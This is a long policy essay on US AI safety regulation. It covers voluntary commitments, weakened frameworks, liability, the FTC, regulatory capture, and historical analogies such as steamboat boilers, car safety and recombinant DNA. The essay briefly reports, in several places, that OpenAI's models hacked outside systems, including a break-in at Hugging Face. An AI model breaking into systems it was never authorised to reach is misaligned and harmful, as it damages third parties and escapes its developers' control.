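The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from nine more over the following year. These included promises to have outsiders test their models, protect the models' weights from theft, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

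The scores understate what companies did because they count only public evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. But outsiders have little reason to trust a company whose promises they can't check, even if it keeps them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more joined later. By late 2025, 12 companies had published a framework. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

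The quality of the frameworks also varied. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025). The scores ran from 8% to 35%. The criteria are demanding and SaferAI wants stricter risk management, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how good the frameworks are. A more informative result is that a company could have scored 52% just by copying the best parts of the other frameworks. Hardly any company said which abilities would make it pause development, although that was a central part of the Seoul promise.

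Companies have also weakened their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company alone to keep such a commitment while competitors raced ahead.

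Both companies had a reasonable argument, since the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on. Anthropic also replaced its pledge with regular public reports on risk. But the main weakness of self-regulation is that companies back away from their promises under competitive pressure, which is when the public most needs those promises. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because large developers can still weaken their frameworks as long as they explain the change.

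### How much of the harm a company bears

Even a sensible, well-run company will take too few precautions if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose that a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by *r*. It is worth *r* × *H* a year to everyone else, where *H* is the damage the disaster would do them. To the company it is worth

*r* × (*B* + *q* × *H*)

where *B* is the business the company would lose and *q* is the share of the damage that it expects a court to make it pay.

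If a precaution makes a $100 billion disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely each year, it is worth $100 million a year to the public. It is worth only $70 million a year to a company that would lose $40 billion of business in the disaster and expects to pay 30% of the damage. The company will buy the precaution at $60 million a year but not at $80 million. Self-interest therefore leads companies to take many of the precautions that are worthwhile for the public, as Trump says, but not all of them.

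The gap is larger for a small company because it can't lose more than it has. To a start-up worth $10 billion, the same precaution is worth at most $10 million a year, even if the victims were certain to win in court. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, which the largest developers mostly aren't. According to a Reuters account relayed by Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company of that size could pay for nearly any disaster except the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic warns investors about in the same document.

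Investors give AI companies reasons both to prioritize safety and to neglect it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety above their share price. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

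Other industries have tried self-regulation with mixed results. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members did not cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies and may have cut it more slowly. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could join to improve its reputation without changing its practices.

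American nuclear operators did better after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they founded an institute that inspects every plant and shares its ratings with the other operators' chief executives. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, credits it with large safety improvements in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The operators knew that one more accident could shut down all of them, and the institute could turn to a federal regulator if a company ignored it. AI developers may share the operators' fear of a shutdown, but the accord has no regulator to turn to.

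### Lawsuits

Whether existing law is enough depends largely on how well lawsuits can take the place of safety rules. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, sets out when each works better. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and they cost nothing until someone gets hurt. Rules have the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the damage or would probably escape being sued. The first two points support Trump's opposition to AI regulation, and the other two count against it for the largest harms.

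Courts can handle harm to one identifiable person. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The chat logs showed what the bot had written, and only one chatbot was involved.

A catastrophe would be much harder to trace. Suppose a terrorist releases a virus after asking several models for help, including a Chinese model running on a private computer. The victims would have to prove which models' answers made a difference and that the developers should be liable for someone else's crime. Courts usually require that the crime was foreseeable. A company's safety framework could help prove this because it lists the dangers the company had in mind. That gives companies a legal reason to list fewer dangers.

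Blame is easier to assign when a model causes harm by itself, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. But the harm in such cases has been small so far, and ordinary damages don't account for harm that nearly happened.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still have the money. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. An accident that did $5 million of damage could therefore cost a developer perhaps $50 million in all, even if it had carried a 1% chance of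 killing thousands. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation. Senator Josh Hawley has said he plans a bill on AI companies' liability.

### Prosecutors and the FTC

The main federal criminal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. If a model breaks into a company that its developer never meant to attack, prosecutors may find no one with the necessary intent. The FBI can pursue criminals who use AI, but prosecution is a poor substitute for making developers careful.

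The FTC has used existing law the most. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

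The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The words "likely to cause" mean the FTC can act before an injury occurs.

The FTC has stretched this power to cover a new technology before. Congress never passed a general law on data security, so the FTC treated poor security as an unfair practice, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a case against the hotel chain Wyndham. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without saying what that meant. An order requiring OpenAI to train its models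 safely would face the same objection.

The FTC's penalties are also weak. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away its usual way of making companies return money. Deception law also gives companies a reason to make fewer safety promises, since they can be held to the ones they make.

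The accord might help here, because a company that publicly promises to hire an auditor by 31 December and doesn't may have deceived its customers. The FTC has brought deception cases over broken privacy pledges. In a case over the accord, it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that runs the accord, so he would be investigating companies that he also works with as a partner.

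Relying on existing law has drawbacks for the companies too. Anthropic said the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Under a specific law, the company would at least have known in advance what the government expected.

### The power of a new regulator

Even people who accept that existing law leaves a gap may not trust the government to fill it. Senator Ted Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety, but he blocked Warner's bill on 29 September, objecting that it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department. Roll Call reports that he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

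This objection is strongest against a power to approve or block models. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for news and advice, so an official who can delay a release could demand changes unrelated to safety. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that regulators may not use their power over companies to punish speech they dislike, but a company that needs approval next month may quietly give in rather than sue. The objection is much weaker against audits and published frameworks, because they don't give officials an approval to withhold.

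Recent events show the worry is reasonable. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what he considers ideological bias. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, finding that they were probably retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

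The Defense Department dispute supports Cruz's faith in judges, but it also shows that the government can put political pressure on a developer without any AI safety law. The administration did so again in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. The executives were anonymous and had an interest in fewer restrictions of any kind, and nobody has measured the damage. Still, the admission was awkward for them, because the industry had donated heavily to Trump in the hope of being left alone.

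A statute can limit officials as well as empower them, by specifying what they must prove, how long an order lasts and who hears the appeal. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already testing models informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it". The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that now oversees the accord. Representative Lori Trahan argues that the public could follow this oversight more easily if Commerce ran it, as her bill proposes, and not the national security agencies.

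Congress could meet much of Cruz's objection by involving judges earlier. The FRONTIER Act lets a company challenge a final suspension in court after the Commerce Department has issued it. A stricter version would require the department to persuade a judge first, as police must to get a search warrant. This could be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day. A judge would still depend on experts to say whether a model was dangerous, and the best-informed experts mostly work for the developers.

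Even a carefully written law would not fully answer the objection, because a new statute would not by itself remove the export control powers that the administration used in June. A president who disliked a company could choose whichever power had fewer safeguards. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to hold back an American model on safety grounds.

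## Whether the motives of those who want rules count against the rules

When reporters asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation, he replied, "We could put guardrails," but said that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Erickson and Halpin, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*).

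The question came after a week of warnings from inside the industry. AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours.

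By 14 September Trump was calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy". But he said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of 'sick conspiracy'* (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings were baseless.

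Trump's adviser David Sacks has attacked the same people for longer and in more detail. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation of their own industry to benefit themselves. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he feared a "fit of pessimism" and called the "doomer" mindset a "self-inflicted injury" (Bove 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). When Amodei published a new plan on 30 November, Sacks called that regulatory capture too.

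The two charges don't fit together well, because a doomer sincerely believes in the danger, while a fearmonger exaggerates it for profit. Sacks addressed this in March 2026, when he allowed that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology but said that its proposals would protect big companies from newcomers regardless (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). This claim about the rules' effects could be true even if everyone at Anthropic were honest. Neither charge settles whether the danger is real.

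### When a motive is evidence

A selfish motive can't make a prediction false. A roofer who says a roof is about to leak wants the job, but may still be right. A homeowner who can inspect the roof doesn't need to consider the roofer's motives. Motives matter when people can't check a claim and have to rely on the speaker's word, as most of the public does with AI.

Bayes' rule shows how much they matter. Let *p* be the probability that someone gave the danger before hearing a warning, *a* the probability that the company would issue the warning if the danger were real, and *b* the probability that it would issue the same warning if the danger were not. After the warning, the probability should be

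(*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose *p* is 10% and *a* is 0.9. If the company profits from alarm, it might well issue a warning even when there is nothing to fear, so let *b* be 0.6. The warning then raises the probability only from 10% to 14%. If the company would rarely issue a false warning (*b* = 0.1), the warning raises the probability to 50%.

A profit motive can therefore make a warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. If the company would issue it just as often whether or not the danger was real (*b* = 0.9), the probability stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the company warned less often when the danger was real than when it wasn't. So accepting everything Sacks says about Anthropic's motives doesn't support Trump's claim that these things "won't happen".

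Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on trusting anyone's predictions. Hugging Face itself confirmed the break-in by OpenAI's models, and it has little to gain from a scare that leads to restrictions on the open models it hosts.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's

The capture argument is worth taking seriously because economists have found the pattern in many industries. George Stigler of the University of Chicago set out the standard version in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit and that, besides subsidies, they most want the state to control the entry of new competitors.

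Suppose a rule keeps out newcomers and so costs each American $1 a year in higher prices. Three established companies would share about $340 million a year, or more than $110 million each. They would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would contact a senator over $1. Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set stricter limits where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks competed best on those routes, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks.

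Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that groups with different motives can support the same law. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday sales were wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers hardly had to argue for them.

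The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and chief executives who want a government-approved cartel are the bootleggers.

If large AI developers want safety rules mainly to keep out competitors, Stigler's theory implies that they should want the duties to apply to small companies too and should resist exemptions. Compliance should cost enough to matter to a newcomer. The developers should also oppose duties that fall only on themselves, and most of the industry's political money should go to supporters of regulation. In Yandle's version, capture can occur even when some supporters are sincere, because "bootleggers", who profit from the rules, can support them too. Evidence of their influence should be sought in the details of the bill.

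### What the developers have asked for

The evidence on exemptions mostly contradicts Sacks. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which has a $500 million revenue threshold. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei responded to the charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training.

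The cost of compliance is also too low to keep many competitors out. Even $1 million a year is trivial next to the billions a newcomer would need to spend on computing to compete with Anthropic.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks replied to Amodei's November plan that big labs can absorb fixed costs but that this "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. That would be a serious flaw in a law that covered such models, but a bank that adapts someone else's model uses far too little computing power of its own to count as a frontier developer under SB 53.

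His argument is much stronger against a system of permits. In September, Democratic Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont announced an AI Regulator Act. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), it would create a regulator that could certify advanced models in advance and pause some releases for up to six months. An established developer can keep selling its old model during the pause, but a start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell and may run out of money. Such a rule can therefore protect incumbents even if there is no fee and the regulator treats every company alike.

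Some of the developers' requests do fit the theory. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an American-led international body that certifies countries and companies, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for this, unlike most start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which compete with the closed models they sell (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). The warnings have a real safety reason, since nobody can recall a downloaded model, and Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room" for open weights. But these warnings also serve the companies' commercial interests, so they deserve more skepticism.

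Antitrust is the other such case. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because customers then have no alternative. But each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone. A general waiver would allow a cartel, as Sacks warned, but Congress could instead permit agreements on safety tests or pauses, with a government official present, and still forbid any discussion of prices or customers.

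| Request | Who would bear most of the cost | Does it fit the capture theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and audits above a revenue threshold | The largest developers | Poorly |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Developers at the frontier | Poorly, if smaller developers are exempt |
| Certification of companies | Newcomers | Well |
| Closer scrutiny of open-weight models | Open-model developers and their users | Well |
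| A waiver of antitrust law | Customers | Well, unless it is narrow |
| Limits on chip exports | Nvidia and Chinese developers | Partly |

The last row comes from a Washington Examiner article that accuses Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting liability, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. Export limits hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they don't stop American start-ups, which may even find chips easier to buy.

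### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would presumably have written a tough bill, but safety advocates complained that this one was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

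The draft counts against Sacks's version of the capture argument, because light rules do little to keep out start-ups. But it supports a broader version, in which a company that helps to write its own rules shapes them to suit itself. Under the draft, Anthropic would have faced a weak regulator, evaluators without licences, and fewer state laws.

Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and government authority to block training or releases. Perhaps Anthropic changed its mind after the backlash, or perhaps the October draft was what it thought Congress might pass. A more cynical explanation is that it asks for more in public than in private. The next draft Anthropic gives legislators will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay or speculation about its motives.

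Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, responds sensibly to this kind of worry. He thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but he wouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk of capture is a reason for Congress to be careful about who writes the bill and to publish who asked for each clause. It is a reason to have no rule only if Congress can't do both.

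### Where the political money goes

The theory fits the evidence on political spending least well. Leading the Future, the best-known AI super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its main backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports one national framework in place of state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

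Axios reports that the group had $31 million at the end of June 2026, after transferring $20 million to affiliates. It supports candidates in both parties, and in September it announced plans to spend six figures on each of four House Democrats. That month more than 170 Democratic organisers and campaign staff urged their party's leaders to refuse its money.

The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on its own super PACs for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Nobody has a full count, but the known sums from opponents of state AI laws are several times larger. Most of the big AI companies have not acted as if safety rules would benefit them.

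These groups don't oppose all rules. Leading the Future, for example, says it favours "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework". Stigler thought that industries usually get the regulation they want, so a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws would also be capture in his sense. The capture hypothesis therefore applies to Leading the Future at least as well as to Anthropic.

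Brockman is on both sides. On 30 November he and Altman published a memo arguing for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, under which labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. It would be useful to know whether he wants the candidates he helps elect to vote for such limits.

### Supporters with less to gain

Anthropic's actions are some evidence that Amodei is sincere. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that the company had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A company that only wanted to frighten regulators could have skipped the delay. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety, and a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to look responsible.

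The critics also disagree about whether warnings about AI help the companies that issue them. The investor Gavin Baker, who appeared with Sacks on a podcast in August, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres, according to Kahn. If Baker is right, the warnings have hurt Anthropic's business, which makes a profit motive less likely.

Coxon gave up a job in one of the best-paid fields to say that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In the formula, *b* should be lower for people like these than for a chief executive. However, resigning can also bring attention, and a sincere person can still be wrong.

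More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a higher count the next day. Most signatories presumably have more to lose than to gain from a slowdown, because their pay depends partly on their employers' growth. But some of them, including Amodei, run the companies.

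A thousand signatures from AI researchers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements, because AI researchers read the same papers and socialize with each other. If two people with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6 reached their views independently, hearing both would raise the probability from 10% to 20%. If the second had picked up the view from the first, hearing both would raise it only to 14%, the same as hearing the first alone.

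Academics face less commercial pressure, but much of the money for AI safety research has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. This is a fair reason to check who funds a particular study, but it does little to explain why researchers with no such grants often say the same thing. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 58% of the general public.

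Demand for AI safety rules comes from both the left and the right, which makes a "conspiracy" an odd explanation for it. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) mentions a September conference on AI at which both Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon were due to speak.

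Polls are poor evidence about the danger, because most voters know about it only from the people whose motives are in question. The Gallup question also mentioned slower progress but not China, and a different wording could easily have lowered the result. Sacks prefers a different poll, in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI more beneficial than harmful. That poll measures general attitudes toward AI, including its effects on jobs, and people who expect great benefits from AI can still want it audited.

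### The interests of those who oppose rules

The same test applies to the opponents. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, and those stakes would be worth less if rules delayed the companies' products. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so anything that slows training reduces its sales. In September 2025 it attacked a bill on chip exports and blamed earlier limits on "doomer science fiction". Sacks is a technology investor whose holdings included 449 companies with ties to AI, according to a November 2025 count by the *New York Times*. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, and he denied any conflict of interest.

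Trump also has political interests here. He has tied his economic record to the AI boom, and in 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. He could still be right about the policy despite these interests.

Suppose an investor in AI would say there was no danger with a probability of 0.9 if that were true and 0.6 if it were false. Hearing the investor say it should lower someone's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 7%. If the speaker were instead someone whose probability of saying it falsely was only 0.1, the estimate should fall to about 1%. Trump's "won't happen" is probably closer to the investor's case, because he gave the reporters no reason for it and has publicly staked a lot on AI's success.

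## Past disputes in which the predicted damage did not come

Industries facing their first safety rules have often predicted ruin, and supporters of AI rules point to the many cases in which it never came. A case is informative only if the prediction is on record and someone measured what followed. It also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, since an industry can grow despite a rule that holds it back. The technology should also resemble AI in how fast it changes and in who bears the harm. People who buy an unsafe car take much of the risk themselves and can pay for a safer one, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have dealt with the developer.

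No past case meets all of these conditions, but steamboats, cars and genetic engineering each meet some of them. Unlike nuclear power and drug approval, all three came out fairly well for the supporters of rules, so they can't show how often industry's warnings are wrong.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats carried much of the trade of the early American West, and their boilers repeatedly exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of some 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. Their laws applied only to travel within each state and were "virtually ineffective", according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

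After a steamboat explosion near Memphis killed some 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal research grant, and the researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. In 1838, after another explosion killed 151 people, Congress passed a weak law that required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. The inspectors' only income was the $5 fee that the boat's owner paid.

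The act of 1852 was much stronger. It created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors licensed pilots and engineers and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The act also required each boat to have a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

Opponents, most of them Democrats, argued mainly from property rights. Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey asked what would be left of human liberty if Congress went much further. Shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose the law, while those on the western rivers wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections, which it did. These arguments contain no forecast of lost trade to compare with the outcome.

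In the eight years up to 1852, the western rivers had about 8.6 explosions and 99 deaths for every billion miles that passengers and crew travelled. In the next eight years, the rates fell to 2.3 and 28. Passengers also travelled 37% more miles in 1860 than in 1852, so the law evidently didn't ruin the business.

But boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders adopted better iron and a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 act. They estimated 9.5 explosions per billion miles for 1853, when the actual rate was 2.2, and 3.7 for 1860, when the actual rate was still 2.2. The act therefore seems to have sped up an improvement that would partly have happened anyway. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 law and suggest that federal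 research on boilers may have done more for safety than either act.

Steamboats remained dangerous. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths that year, only 80 of them from explosions. According to ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, the boilers of the badly overloaded *Sultana* exploded in April 1865 and killed an estimated 1,500 to 1,900 people, more than died on the *Titanic*.

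This case is a poor guide to regulating early, because Congress acted after decades of deaths. It is more useful for designing inspections. Both acts required inspections, but only the second specified a test and stopped inspectors from depending on the owners for their income. The outside auditors in the White House accord on AI will depend on the companies they audit, much as inspectors did under the 1838 act.

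### Cars

By the mid-1960s, road accidents were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed car design as well as drivers, and in 1966 Congress created federal safety standards with hardly any opposition in the final votes. The first standards, for 1968 models, required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

Henry Ford II called many of the draft car safety standards unreasonable and said his company would have to close if it couldn't meet them. Regulators dropped or softened several before they took effect, and the company stayed open. In 1977 Ford said on television that cars would not have become as safe without a federal law.

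The dispute over exhaust emissions followed a similar course. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975. General Motors later said that fitting catalytic converters to all its 1975 models might halt its entire output.

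Carmakers put converters on most 1975 models, and production continued. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Congress repeatedly postponed the deadlines that Iacocca had warned about. Carmakers did not have to meet the original limits until 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide, and the 1990s for nitrogen oxides. Iacocca was wrong that the industry couldn't survive such limits, but he may have been right that it couldn't meet them by 1975.

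Airbags took longer still. The government first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969. In a taped meeting in April 1971, Ford and Iacocca complained to President Richard Nixon that safety rules were driving up prices and that Japanese carmakers were ready to take the market. Regulators then issued, delayed and withdrew one version after another. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had scrapped the requirement without a good enough reason. Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

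The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. It estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together, including some that carmakers adopted voluntarily, saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. It also found that the safety standards added an average of $839 to the cost of a 2001 car, about 4% of the price.

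Critics of airbags were right about some things. Early airbags killed more than 290 people in crashes they could otherwise have survived, many of them children, before carmakers made the bags less forceful. The benefits were also smaller than NHTSA predicted in 1977, when it expected automatic protection to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, partly because far more people now wear seat belts, which leaves fewer people for airbags to save.

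What would have happened without regulation is harder to establish for cars than for steamboats. Deaths per mile driven fell by 8% in the decade before 1967 and by 39% in the decade after, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. But the rate had also fallen by about two thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, without federal standards. The national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress adopted in 1974 to save fuel, explains part of the fall after 1967.

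The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that car safety standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Drivers do respond this way to some extent, but later research mostly found the effect much too small to cancel the benefit. For example, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that greater seat belt use clearly reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers were more dangerous to others.

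Emission rules raised prices, but usually by less than either the industry or the EPA had forecast. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a comparison of forecasts with actual price changes for eleven vehicle standards and six fuel standards. Most forecasts were too high, and the industry's tended to be further off than the EPA's. Higher prices for new cars also lead people to keep their old, dirtier ones for longer. Similarly, an AI rule that delayed safer new models could keep people using less safe ones for longer.

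Imports rose from about 15% of American car sales in 1970 to more than 25% in 1980, so Iacocca's warning about Japan came true in a sense. But imported cars had to meet the same standards, and the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 made small Japanese cars much more attractive. Honda also benefited from the emission rules because it developed an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter.

This equal treatment would be harder to achieve for AI, because the government can turn away an imported car that breaks the rules but can't easily stop people from downloading a Chinese model.

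### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Some worried that this could create dangerous microbes, and in 1974 they asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American biomedical research, turned these into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, but bound only researchers at institutions that received NIH funding.

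Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop Harvard's planned P3 laboratory. The city suspended P3 research and appointed a board of ordinary residents. After hearing 75 hours of testimony, the board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by nine votes to none. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies. It also required laboratories to write a safety manual, put a community representative on their safety committee, and monitor whether the microbes they used were surviving in workers' bodies. A city committee reviewed every proposal. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments, and the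 city could fine a violator $200 a day or close the laboratory.

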